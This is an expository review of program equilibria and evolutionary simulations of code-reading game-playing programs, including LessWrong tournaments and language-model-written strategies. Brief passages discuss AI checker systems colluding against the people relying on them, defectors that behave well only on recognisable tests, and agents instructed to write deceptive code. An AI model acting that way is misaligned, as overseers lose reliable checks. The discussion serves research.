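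When a search for a proof fails, there is not always a short proof that it failed. For example, a program might search, up to some length limit, for a proof that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. No proof of this failure can fit within the same limit, because it would also prove that the program defects, and the search would have found it.

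How DupocBot plays against EBot and DBot depends on an open problem in logic, which is how long a proof a system needs to show that it contains no contradiction of length n or less. The proof's length must grow at least as fast as some power of n, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result on whether a length of about n is enough. Their main analysis assumes that DupocBot finds no short proof, so DupocBot defects against EBot and DBot and earns 3 from each. If it does find one, it cooperates with both, and each program earns 2 in those games.

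PrudentBot, which is not among the eight, also depends on whether short proofs of failure are available. It has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the original version does this in PA+1. When proofs have a length limit, a higher limit would help, but a stronger proof system would not. Duclaux and colleagues found that if all programs share one limit and short proofs of failure are unavailable, PrudentBot defects against DupocBot and even against its own copies. If short proofs are available, it cooperates with both. Garrabrant's cooperative mixture needs a PrudentBot that cooperates with its copies and with FairBot, so it is uncertain whether the mixture would work if all programs shared one limit.

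### Three groups of equilibria

The Nash equilibria of the eight-program game fall into three separate groups.

| Programs used | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot, 1/6 EBot | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| DefectBot, alone or with up to 1/3 OBot | 0 | 0 |

Duclaux and colleagues list 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points that can be mixed to produce all the others. The cooperative group accounts for 16, since each player can use any of its four corner strategies. The defecting group has two corner strategies, which gives four more. The last is the partly cooperative mixture.

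In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. Let c and t be the shares of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, with DupocBot making up the rest. By the payoff table, DefectBot would earn 3c and OBot would earn 2c + 3t. Neither can earn more than 2, the payoff from full cooperation. The limit on DefectBot means that c is at most 2/3, and the limit on OBot means that DupocBot makes up at least a third of the share not held by CooperateBot. Even when c is 2/3, DupocBot's share is therefore at least 1/9.

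The other two groups are not neutrally stable, which follows from the payoffs but is not stated in the study. Against the partly cooperative mixture, DupocBot earns 3/2, the same as the residents. But DupocBot earns 2 against its own copies, while the residents average 5/6 against DupocBot. DupocBot can therefore invade the mixture from any positive share, and it can invade the defecting group as FairBot does.

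### Where 1,000 populations ended

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations uniformly from all possible mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them converged to full cooperation. The table shows which programs still made up at least one in a million of the population.

| Surviving programs | Runs |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot | 955 |
| TitForTatBot and DupocBot | 30 |
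| DupocBot alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DupocBot | 7 |

Once the other five programs die out, the survivors all earn 2 and their shares stop changing. The final mixture therefore depends on the starting shares and on what happened before then. CooperateBot loses share to DupocBot when there are many DefectBots, DBots or EBots, and TitForTatBot loses share to DupocBot whenever OBots or CupodBots are present. These five opponents usually die out before eliminating CooperateBot or TitForTatBot, but in the eight runs where DupocBot survived alone, they lasted long enough to eliminate both. DupocBot's final share ranged from 15 to 100 per cent.

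Under the other answer to the proof-length question, DupocBot earns less from EBot and DBot, and they earn more from it. Cooperation was slightly less likely in this case, with 959 of 1,000 populations reaching it. The other 41 still consisted of defectors when the simulations stopped after a billion units of time.

Under the replicator equation, those 41 populations would eventually reach cooperation too. If DupocBot has a tiny share y in a population of DefectBots, its advantage is only about 2y, so it needs roughly 1/(2y) units of time to become common. For DupocBot to remain rare for a billion units, its share must have fallen to about one in two billion or less. In any population of ordinary size, a share that small means DupocBot has died out.

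Changing the list of programs had a similar effect. When CupodBot was removed, 100 per cent of the populations still reached full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues then added two "trolls" to the original eight, each of which cooperates with everyone except one particular program, and 97.5 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation. Against the troll that targets DupocBot, DefectBot scores 3 and DupocBot scores 0, so DupocBot can become very rare before the troll disappears.

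Adding two more programs restored the figure to 100 per cent. One of them, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's. It makes the same moves as DupocBot against all eight original programs, but the troll doesn't recognise it. CIMCIC survived alongside DupocBot in every run. This suggests cooperation is safer with several different proof-based cooperators than with one, since a program that targets one program's text can't stop them all.

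### Reasoning costs and missing programs

Reasoning does not reduce the payoffs of DupocBot or the simulating programs. If it did, CooperateBot would become more common relative to them in the cooperative mixture until DefectBot could invade, unless another program exploited the CooperateBots, as PrudentBot does in Garrabrant's model.

The open question about proofs determines whether any of the eight programs can take PrudentBot's place. In the main analysis, EBot exploits CooperateBot but loses to DupocBot. If the question has the other answer, EBot cooperates with DupocBot and earns 2 + c − 3t in the cooperative mixture, so it gains whenever CooperateBots outnumber TitForTatBots by more than three to one.

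Duclaux and colleagues describe the cooperative group as unchanged under that answer, but their payoffs imply that its membership changes. For example, a mixture of 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot is no longer an equilibrium, because an EBot would earn 8/3 in it.

The list of programs was kept short because adding strictly dominated programs leaves the equilibria unchanged. However, a program that eventually disappears can still affect which equilibrium a population reaches, as the trolls did without ever joining the cooperative group.

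The list also leaves out programs that would matter more, such as the version of CliqueBot that cooperates with its copies only half the time. A population that started mostly with that version would stay at an average payoff of 1, so the finding that every population reaches full cooperation holds for these eight programs but not for code-reading programs in general.

### Drift among the survivors

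The simulations have no mutation or random drift, so the surviving mixtures do not change. The calculations here use the payoff table and the main assumption about proofs, but are not part of the study.

CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all earn 2, so in a finite population their shares would drift at random. If no other program enters, each one's chance of eventually replacing the other two equals its current share. DupocBots that make up 15 per cent of the population would therefore die out about 85 per cent of the time.

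Before that happens, drift would usually allow another program to invade. As in a population of FairBots, DefectBots can spread for a time once CooperateBots exceed 2/3. OBots can enter once DupocBots make up less than a third of the programs other than CooperateBot. Because OBots exploit TitForTatBots and cooperate with CooperateBots, they leave behind a population with relatively more CooperateBots, closer to the point at which DefectBots can spread. DupocBot is therefore neutrally stable but not robust against indirect invasions.

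If DupocBot did die out, occasional mutations could produce a longer cycle. OBots would displace TitForTatBots. CooperateBots would then displace OBots, because a CooperateBot earns 2 from an OBot while two OBots earn 0 from each other. DefectBots could take over from the CooperateBots, and new DupocBots or TitForTatBots could then spread among the DefectBots. Cooperation would collapse and return, as it does in the cycles that arise when modelling carries a payoff penalty, but here drift would start the cycle.

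More frequent mutation would have a different effect. Suppose new mutants keep each of the five eliminated programs at a small share m of the population. The survivors then earn

- CooperateBot: 2 − 9m,
- TitForTatBot: 2 − 3m,
- DupocBot: 2 − m.

A steady supply of exploiters and other unsuccessful programs would therefore favour DupocBot. In a population of 100 with m at 0.1 per cent, these differences are too small to outweigh chance, but in a very large population they would shift the mixture towards DupocBot. Under the other answer to the proof-length question, DupocBot and TitForTatBot would both earn 2 − 3m, so in this calculation selection would not stop TitForTatBot from gaining share from DupocBot by chance.

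Critch and colleagues asked under what conditions a population containing DupocBots would evolve until every program rewards cooperation it can easily verify. For these eight programs, the answer may depend on whether new mutants arrive often enough to counteract drift.

### Partial information about the opponent

Reading an opponent's entire source code is an extreme case of transparency. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) had already studied players who are only partly transparent to each other. It found that if players only need to believe in one another's rationality, equilibria can support any outcome that gives each player at least the minimum they could secure alone.

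In Duclaux and colleagues' version, a program receives a belief about its opponent that assigns a probability to each of the eight programs. The belief gives the highest probability to the actual opponent and some to programs that resemble it. In one set of simulations, two programs resemble each other if they make the same moves against most opponents; in the other, they do if their source code is similar.

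The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. At level 0, all eight programs remain equally likely, and at level 1, the opponent is fully identified. A level of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs.

Each program also has a caution parameter. The program adds up the probabilities of all the opponents it would cooperate with under full information, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution. With full information, DupocBot cooperates with three of the eight programs. At transparency 0, those three have a total probability of 0.375, so a DupocBot with a caution of 0.5 defects against everyone. At intermediate levels, an opponent that looks enough like programs that cooperate can exploit DupocBot.

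The table shows the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. Duclaux and colleagues tested levels 0.01 apart.

| Caution | Threshold when similar programs act alike | Threshold when similar programs have similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no population ended there once transparency reached the threshold.

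Below the threshold, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges of low transparency, such as 0.34 to 0.37 at a caution of 0.9, and only with information about behaviour. In those ranges, populations cycled among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and mutual cooperation occurred about a fifth of the time.

The change is so sharp partly because the decision rule switches a program's move as soon as the total probability passes its caution level. A tiny increase in transparency can therefore change an entry in the payoff table. Programs that became gradually more willing to cooperate might produce a smoother transition. The result for a caution of 1 follows from the set-up, because below full transparency every belief gives some probability to all eight programs, including ones that DupocBot would defect against.

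The single threshold also depends on the assumption about proof lengths. Under the other assumption, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency. But at the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, then disappear and return as transparency rises.

Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems meant to check one another's work. Cooperation between such systems could mean collusion against the people relying on the checks, in which case greater transparency between the systems would be harmful. The researchers expect a similar effect in advanced language models, but their evidence comes only from these small programs, which they acknowledge are very different.

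### When a defector can look like a cooperator

Information about an opponent supports cooperation only if it reveals a change in the opponent's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player submits and any information that program receives, the player could switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move the player wants. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria produce exactly the outcomes of the original game's pure Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

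Two programs can't cooperate in equilibrium if one player can switch to a defector that the opponent can't distinguish from the original program. The opponent would receive the same information and still cooperate, so the player who switched would earn 3 instead of 2. In a population, these defectors would displace the cooperators just as DefectBot displaces CooperateBot, because the cooperators would treat both types alike.

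Such look-alikes are possible when an opponent sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, because a defector can cooperate on those inputs and defect on all others. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter this only if the program cannot tell them apart from the real interaction, and they compare the problem to AI systems that recognise when people are evaluating them.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for cooperation to fail. With two possible moves, it requires every program to share its appearance with at least one other, so eight programs could have at most four distinct appearances. In the simulations, all eight produce different beliefs at any transparency above 0, so the theorem does not apply. Yet at a transparency of 0.47 and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. The beliefs differed too little for cautious programs to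 treat cooperators and defectors differently in the way cooperation requires.

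## Programs written by people and by language models

Researchers chose the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested, but entrants in a contest often submit programs that a theorist would leave out.

### A repeated-game contest in 2011

In 2011, a member of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, invited others to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. According to the announcement, *Prisoner’s Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory*, every match lasted exactly 100 turns. A program had access to the turn number and all earlier moves in the match, but not to its opponent's source code.

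There were two competitions. In the round-robin, each program played every other program once. In the evolutionary competition, all programs started with the same number of copies, and copies were paired at random. Each program's share of the next generation equalled its share of the points. The population stayed at about 2,000, and the program with the most copies after 100 generations won.

The organiser received 25 entries, counted identical ones once and added a program that moved at random, for a total of 22. Fifteen of these cooperated for the first 90 turns with any opponent that did the same. The table gives round-robin results for each type of program. Two players who always cooperated would earn 400 each in a match.

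| Type of program | Average total | Average per match |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of Tit-for-Tat | 7,197 | 343 |
| Programs that defect forever after enough provocation | 7,144 | 340 |
| Long lists of special instructions | 6,551 | 312 |
| Unclassified | 5,964 | 284 |
| Clique programs | 4,372 | 208 |
| DefectBot | 3,174 | 151 |

The winner played Tit-for-Tat until the last two turns and then defected. It also switched to permanent defection against opponents that defected too often. Programs that never defected first did not finish in the top five. DefectBot and one of the clique programs won every match except one draw but finished last because mutual defection earned them few points.

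The same program won the evolutionary competition. DefectBot, the random program and that clique program were extinct by generation 6. An elaborate program that estimated how its opponent would respond to each move was also extinct by then. It lost points in the game while it experimented. It also slowed the simulation badly, but the rules set no penalty for running time.

The clique programs had to recognise their copies by their moves, which lowered their scores. One of them opened with five defections and cooperated afterwards only if its opponent had done the same. Two copies could score at most 385 each, but the program scored only 106 against Tit-for-Tat. Tit-for-Tat scored 99 against the clique program and 400 against its own copies. On these figures, the clique program needed slightly more than half the population to outperform Tit-for-Tat, and it started with one copy in 22. A CliqueBot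 that compares source code needs no such opening, which is partly why it is so stable.

### Defecting one turn earlier

The organiser later added 11 programs by readers of his own blog and ran the enlarged population for 1,000 generations. By generation 600, only three programs remained. The contest winner and one of the new programs defected on the last two turns, and the third, Second Chance, defected on the last three.

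| Generation | Contest winner | Program from the second group | Second Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 300 | 539 | 432 | Fewer than 183 |
| 600 | 932 | 692 | 374 |
| 1,000 | 625 together with the program from the second group | | 1,374 |

The payoffs explain the reversal. Two programs that defect on the last two turns earn 394 points each when they play each other. Against such a program, Second Chance earns 397 and its opponent earns 390. Two copies of Second Chance earn 391 each. Second Chance therefore does better by between 1 and 3 points a match, whatever its share of the population. Because this advantage is so small, the shift took 400 generations in the simulation, close to the figure of about 420 calculated from these scores. Second Chance could benefit from the advantage only after the other programs had disappeared.

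If the residents play Tit-for-Tat but defect on the last k turns, they earn 400 − 3k points a match from one another, and a program that starts defecting one turn earlier earns 403 − 3k from them. Each time the earlier defector replaces the residents, the population's earnings fall by 3 points a match, and a program that defects even earlier can then replace the new residents. Participants in the discussion under the announcement worked out that DefectBot eventually takes over an infinite population containing every such program.

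The process stopped much sooner in a simulation with 2,000 players. After several hundred generations, the earliest defector still surviving started defecting at about turn 80. Programs that defect very early do badly while most opponents still cooperate nearly to the end. For instance, one that defects on the last ten turns earns 376 against ordinary Tit-for-Tat, which earns 400 from its own copies. In a finite population, such programs die out before the population changes enough to favor them, and without mutation they can't return. This sequence depends on a known final turn, so it does not carry over to matches with an uncertain end.

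### Weak opponents and cliques in the Darwin Game

The Darwin Game applies the same kind of selection to a different game. On each turn, each player chooses a whole number from 0 to 5. If the two numbers add up to 5 or less, each player earns the number it chose; otherwise both earn nothing. Two players can split the maximum equally by taking turns choosing 3 while the other chooses 2, which earns each an average of 2.5 per turn.

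A program that always plays 3 earns 3 a turn against one that always plays 2, which is the best available reply to it, but earns nothing against its own copies. Suppose a share w of opponents always play 2 and the rest respond to a constant 3 by also playing 3. The program that always plays 3 then averages 3w a turn, so it falls behind programs that alternate with one another and earn 2.5 once w drops below five sixths. A program that always plays 2 never earns more than 2 a turn, so it becomes rarer among alternators, and the program that always plays 3 earns less as a result. In one 2020 run, *The Darwin Game* lists the program that always played 3 among those extinct by round 10.

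About 30 students in a college class played the game in 2001, and one of them later described it, giving the figures from memory. Each program started with 100 copies and played matches of 102 turns, though nobody knew the length in advance. Some students agreed to submit CliqueBots that would open with 2, 0, 2, cooperate with any program that did the same, and play 3 against all others.

Three members broke the agreement by submitting programs that sent the signal but also cooperated with outsiders. After one round, each of these mimics had grown to about 130 copies, while the loyal CliqueBots had shrunk to about 98. A mimic earned as much from the clique as a loyal member did and more from everyone else. The loyal programs then died out, and the three mimics and one outsider soon made up the whole population. Clique members recognized each other by a signal made of moves, so they could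 not detect the mimics, which comparing source code would have exposed.

The participant thought the clique would have taken over with about two more loyal members. This is plausible because a CliqueBot scores higher when it has more allies, but nobody reran the game to check.

LessWrong members played again in 2020, this time with programs that could read each other's source code. One group, the Clone Army, agreed to submit programs with shared code that would cooperate with each other until round 90 and then follow each member's own instructions. The clones also became more hostile to outsiders over time. In *The Darwin Game Rounds 10 to 20*, an entrant predicted that this hostility would hurt the clones more than their opponents unless the clones reached a critical mass.

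According to *The Darwin Game*, a program called MeasureBot led the official run for the first 20 rounds, helped by the many simple programs in the starting population. EarlyBirdMimicBot overtook it between rounds 21 and 40, largely because of what it earned from the clones. The clones died out before round 90, so their instructions written for the final contest never ran. One clone's author had estimated a 75 per cent chance that a clone would win. MeasureBot died out at about round 436, and EarlyBirdMimicBot eventually eliminated every other program.

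A simple program came second. It opened with 2, then copied its opponent's last number whenever the two players' last numbers added up to 5. Otherwise, it chose at random between the larger of those numbers and 5 minus the larger.

Early growth mattered so much because the 2020 rules gave copies of a program the score for perfect cooperation, 2.5 each per turn, while two different programs usually lost a few points working out which should play 3 first. If each loses c when they meet, and their shares are x and 1 − x, the first earns c(2x − 1) more per match than the second. The more common program therefore grows, as with two rival versions of CliqueBot, but far more slowly.

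Small changes in the software changed the outcome. The organiser had already run the game twice with bugs. In one run, reported in *The Darwin Game*, EarlyBirdMimicBot again exhausted the clones, but at round 500 it still shared the population with three other programs, and their numbers were drifting at random. In the other, the clones won and EarlyBirdMimicBot died out at round 243.

### One round with visible source code

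In 2013, another LessWrong member ran a one-round contest between programs written in Scheme, a programming language in which a program can easily run another program's text. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to answer. If a program failed to answer, it got the score it would have got by cooperating, and its opponent got the score it would have got if that program had defected.

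Each of the 21 entries played all the others once. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three ignored their opponents' source code and moved at random. But with only one round per pair, the scores depended a lot on luck, so three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter ran the contest another 100 times, the ranking changed.

| Program | Contest score | Average of 100 reruns |
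|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with CooperateBot; otherwise waits nine seconds and defects | 33 | 37.1 |
| Simulates its opponent and checks how it handles its own code | 34 | 36.2 |
| Defects at random 80 per cent of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| Simulates its opponent and tries to trick other simulators | 34 | 34.4 |
| Moves by coin toss (two entries) | 36 and 38 | 32.5 and 32.0 |
| Simulates its opponent in a variation on PrudentBot | 25 | 26.6 |
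| CooperateBot (three entries) | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 |
| Searches the opponent's code for telltale words | 20 | 24.2 |

Searching the opponent's code for particular words did worst. The program that did this cooperated with one opponent because its code contained the word "quine", a term for a program that reproduces its own text. It would also have cooperated with DefectBot, whose code contained none of the words it searched for. Simulation did better when it worked, but the variation on PrudentBot crashed whenever its opponent also tried to run another program's code. None of the entrants who explained their programs described a working proof search like FairBot's.

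Simulators had trouble with random programs because a simulated coin toss does not predict the real one. The program with the best average exploited a different weakness. Its author had it cooperate with CooperateBot to pass other programs' tests, then defect against those programs. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about undetectable deviations describes the general case, in which a defector behaves well on the test input.

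The nine-second delay gained no points for the program that used it. It was meant to make opponents that simulated the program run out of time, so that they lost the 1 point they would have got from mutual defection. Lowering a rival's score helps in a contest with 21 entries and one winner, but in a large population with random matching, it helps all of the rival's competitors equally.

The contest had no reproduction, and no program played against a copy of itself, so its scores don't directly measure survival. Two copies of the program with the best average would have defected against each other, so its lead would have shrunk as it spread. A commenter predicted that the random programs would also fail over several generations, once other programs learned to detect them and defect, but nobody tested this. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) attributes the result to fragile program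 analysis, and notes that a 2014 successor provided simulation as a protected, built-in function.

### Language models as authors

Language models can now write such programs in large numbers. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether the models understand them. They gave 12 models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate with CooperateBot for ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when class names and comments were removed, and 84 per cent when every name was scrambled. Programs with random moves were harder to predict, as they were in 2013.

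One model, Kimi-K2, then wrote programs for two games. The first was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The second was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. Each pair of agents played ten matches, and before each match they could rewrite their programs after seeing the opponent's previous code. The programs also received each other's current code when they ran.

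The three types of agent differed only in their instructions:

- Payoff maximisers had to score as much as possible, with no other constraint.
- Cooperative maximisers had to do the same without deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
- Deceptive maximisers had to use deception where it helped, for example by writing misleading code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times and charted the average payoffs in a three-by-three matrix. Every type generally scored best against cooperative agents, which both other types exploited moderately. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, even though they were the only ones that regularly wrote code meant to mislead.

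Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put this matrix into the replicator equation, with each type starting at one third of the population. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over, whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix.

Two differences in the matrix determine how much the outcome depends on the starting mix. Let g be the cooperative type's advantage over the deceptive type when nearly everyone is cooperative, and h the deceptive type's advantage when nearly everyone is deceptive. With only these two types, cooperation spreads if its share exceeds h/(g + h). If g is 0.1 and h is 0.05, the threshold is one third, and cooperation wins from an even split. If the true value of h is 0.2, the threshold is two thirds, and deception wins. These values are only illustrative,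 but g and h are both differences between averages of ten runs, so a modest sampling error could reverse the outcome from an even split. The Coin Game result is less vulnerable to this error, because every starting mix led to the same outcome.

There is much less evidence about other models. All the programs under selection came from Kimi-K2, and the other 11 models only took the comprehension test. Another model might follow the same instructions differently and produce a different matrix.

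Selection in this population also spreads instructions rather than fixed programs. The agents revised their code in response to their current opponent, and fewer than 10 per cent of revisions were unrelated to that opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their programs became simpler over the ten matches, settling on variants of Tit-for-Tat, and relied less on reading the opponent's code, even though there was no penalty for complexity. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Tit-for-Tat's simplicity helped the cooperative type in that game, but acknowledge that the model may have learned such strategies from its training data. A stable population in this experiment has resisted two other sets of instructions, which is a much weaker test than resisting every possible program.

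Three papers from 2026 extend parts of this approach. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, strategies are written in ordinary prose rather than code, and a language model interprets them. The paper argues that two strategies with similar conditions for cooperating will recognise each other, which would avoid CliqueBot's dependence on identical text. *Beyond Static Evaluation* evolves strategy programs written by language models against one another in adversarial games, where there is less to gain from cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* compares agents from several providers, which the experiment with Kimi-K2 did not do.

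### The choice of authors

Theory can predict what happens once a set of programs is given, but it does not predict which programs people will submit. Four of the 25 entrants in 2011 sent DefectBot, although it had done badly in earlier tournaments. In 2013, three sent CooperateBot and none sent DefectBot. One of the three said he had expected the other programs to reward cooperation and didn't know Scheme well enough to write the more complex programs he had planned. Crashes, hostile code and broken agreements, which the models in earlier sections do not include, also affected these contests.

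The same features make it hard to generalise from the results. When the organiser of the 2011 contest added the 11 programs from his blog, the original winner fell to around 15th place in the round-robin, though it still led the evolutionary competition after 100 generations. His rule against duplicates gave DefectBot one starting share instead of four. One entrant got around the rule by adding a tiny chance of cooperation to Tit-for-Tat, hoping to fill the population with similar programs and punish defectors. Some entrants cared more about making a point or amusing themselves than about winning. A later contest, *New Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken Tournament*, drew fewer than eight entries for each game, and its organiser cancelled it.

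A language model can supply thousands of programs, but programs from a single model may all reflect its tendencies, just as forum members' programs reflect their shared habits. All these programs were also written for a game known in advance, unlike the student programs that had to handle unfamiliar games.

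## Programs that choose how to solve a game they have never played

A program that has to play unfamiliar games needs a general rule for choosing an action from the payoffs, whereas a program written for the Prisoner's Dilemma can just contain its author's answer to that game. When programs with general rules compete, a rule spreads if it earns more than other rules across many different games, and how it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma is a by-product of that selection.

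Game theorists call such a rule a solution concept. In the studies below, it takes any game and a position in it, and returns an action for the program and a guess about the opponent's action. Nash equilibrium is one such rule, in which each player's action is a best reply to a correct guess. The earlier models used it as a test of survival, but here it is one of the competing rules.

### Students' programs for random games

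Selten, Abbink and colleagues (2000), in *How to Play 3x3-Games*, asked 36 economics students to write programs that could play any two-player game with three actions per player. A computer drew the payoffs at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99. The students worked in two groups of 18 that had no contact. In each of five tournaments, every program played every other program in its group in both positions of the same 500,000 games, so each program played 17 million times. The programs could not store earlier results. Between tournaments, the students saw how their programs had done in 1,000 of the games and revised them, so selection worked through the students' judgement instead of reproduction.

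About 80 per cent of the games had at least one pure equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. In those games, the programs played a pure equilibrium 51 per cent of the time in the first tournament and 74 per cent in the last. In games with only one, they played it 98 per cent of the time by the end. In games with several, both groups came to favour the one with the highest combined payoff for the two players. Selten and colleagues caution that two groups are a small sample. They also suspect that the design encouraged this choice, because two programs that make it in both positions of every game earn equal totals against each other.

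When a game had no pure equilibrium, none of the programs searched for one in random strategies. Most students combined simpler ideas. The simplest, the "average rule", picks the action with the highest average payoff against an opponent who moves at random. The "first reply" is the best reply to an opponent using the average rule, and the "second reply" is the best reply to the first reply. The table shows the average payoff per game of each rule in the games without a pure equilibrium.

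| Rule | Against the average rule | Against the first reply | Against the second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rule | 62 | 45 | 57 |
| First reply | 76 | 56 | 36 |
| Second reply | 52 | 72 | 50 |

The average rule is the best of the three against the second reply, so the three form a cycle like Rock, Paper, Scissors. Selten and colleagues suggest that this is why no third reply appeared. The only equilibrium among the three is a mixture of 38 per cent average rule, 24 per cent first reply and 38 per cent second reply, which earns 56.0 per game. The students' final programs averaged 58.0 in these games.

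A calculation that is not in the study suggests that a population would settle at that mixture, but the margin is small. When all residents use the same rule, the best newcomer earns 14, 16 or 7 more than the residents earn from each other, depending on the residents' rule, and the worst newcomer earns 10, 11 or 14 less. Under the replicator equation, the population spirals towards the mixture if the product of the three gains is larger than the product of the three losses. The products are 1,568 and 1,540, so rounding in the reported payoffs could reverse the result.

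### Evolving the rules

Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé (2019), in *Evolutionary stable solution concepts for initial play*, replaced the students with genetic programming, which improves programs by copying the successful ones, recombining them and changing them at random.

1. The computer created 2,000 agents with random programs and 1,000 random games. Each player had between two and ten actions, and the payoffs came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, rounded to whole numbers.
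2. Every agent played each game in a random position against a random opponent. Its performance was its total payoff.
3. The computer picked four agents at random and replaced the programs of the two with the lowest totals by copies of the other two agents' programs. It did this 50 times.
4. Some copies exchanged stretches of instructions with each other, and some had one instruction replaced by a random one.
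5. Ten new games replaced ten of the 1,000, and the cycle began again at step 2.

A run lasted 100,000 cycles and used about a million games. The agents met most games more than once, because replacing all 1,000 games each cycle would have taken months of computing. But a program had no record of past games and at most 32 instructions, so it could not memorise answers.

Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé did 100 separate runs and kept all 200,000 final agents. They predict play in a game by averaging what these agents do in it. Lensberg (2020) put the agents on a public web page that solves any game a visitor enters, up to the same size limit.

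### How an agent scores a game

Each agent has two small programs. One scores replies and the other scores solutions. Both work from deviation losses, which are the amounts a player would lose by switching to each of its other actions while the opponent's action stays the same. A negative loss means that switching would pay. For any pair of actions, let d1 and d2 be the lists of deviation losses for the two players. The agent's score for that pair is

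V = f(g(d1), g(d2)).

The reply program g turns each player's list into one number, and the solution program f combines the two numbers into a score, V. The agent calculates V for every pair of actions, picks the pair with the highest score and plays its own action from that pair. The other action is its guess at what the opponent will play. If several pairs tie, it picks one at random.

Nash equilibrium is a special case in which g returns the smallest number in the list, or 0 if none is negative, and f returns the smaller of its two inputs. V is then 0 when neither player could gain by switching, and negative otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, a player who switches away from mutual cooperation gains 1, so V is −1 there. A player who switches away from mutual defection loses 1, so V is 0 there, and the agent defects.

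*Cold play* (Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé, 2021), the final version of the study, reports that nearly all agents' reply programs added up the deviation losses. When both players' totals were positive, nearly all solution programs multiplied them. Choosing the strategy pair with the largest product solves 86 per cent of random games. In the rest, no pair gives both players a positive total, and the agents differ more. A typical agent considers only pairs that give it a positive total, and picks the one that is least bad for its opponent.

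The total is positive exactly when an action earns more than the average of all the player's actions against the same opponent. The evolved rule therefore looks for an outcome in which both players do well compared with choosing their own action at random. Such an outcome need not be an equilibrium, because an action can be far better than average and still be slightly worse than the best one.

### Dividing five dollars

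In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé gave their agents a version with five dollars and whole-dollar offers, in which responders choose in advance the minimum offer they will accept. In this version, any division of the money can occur in a Nash equilibrium. If the responder instead decides after seeing the offer, standard theory predicts that the proposer will keep all or nearly all of the money, because any positive amount is better for the responder than nothing.

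Suppose the proposer offers 2 dollars and the responder's minimum is 2. The proposer keeps 3 dollars. Offering 0 or 1 instead would lose all 3, and offering 3, 4 or 5 would lose 1, 2 or 3, so the losses from the five other offers add up to 12. The responder gets 2 dollars and would lose them by setting a minimum of 3, 4 or 5. A lower minimum would change nothing, so the responder's losses add up to 6. The table gives the same calculation for every case where the offer equals the minimum.

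| Offer and minimum | Proposer's total | Responder's total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No other combination reaches 72, and the evolved agents did offer and demand 2 dollars, or 40 per cent of the total. With 10 dollars, they offered and demanded 4. For larger sums, the product is proportional to s(1 − s)²(1 + s), where s is the responder's share, which is greatest when s is about 39 per cent. People's average offers in experiments are also around 40 per cent. The agents have no preference for fairness, however, because their programs receive only deviation losses and cannot compare the two players' payoffs.

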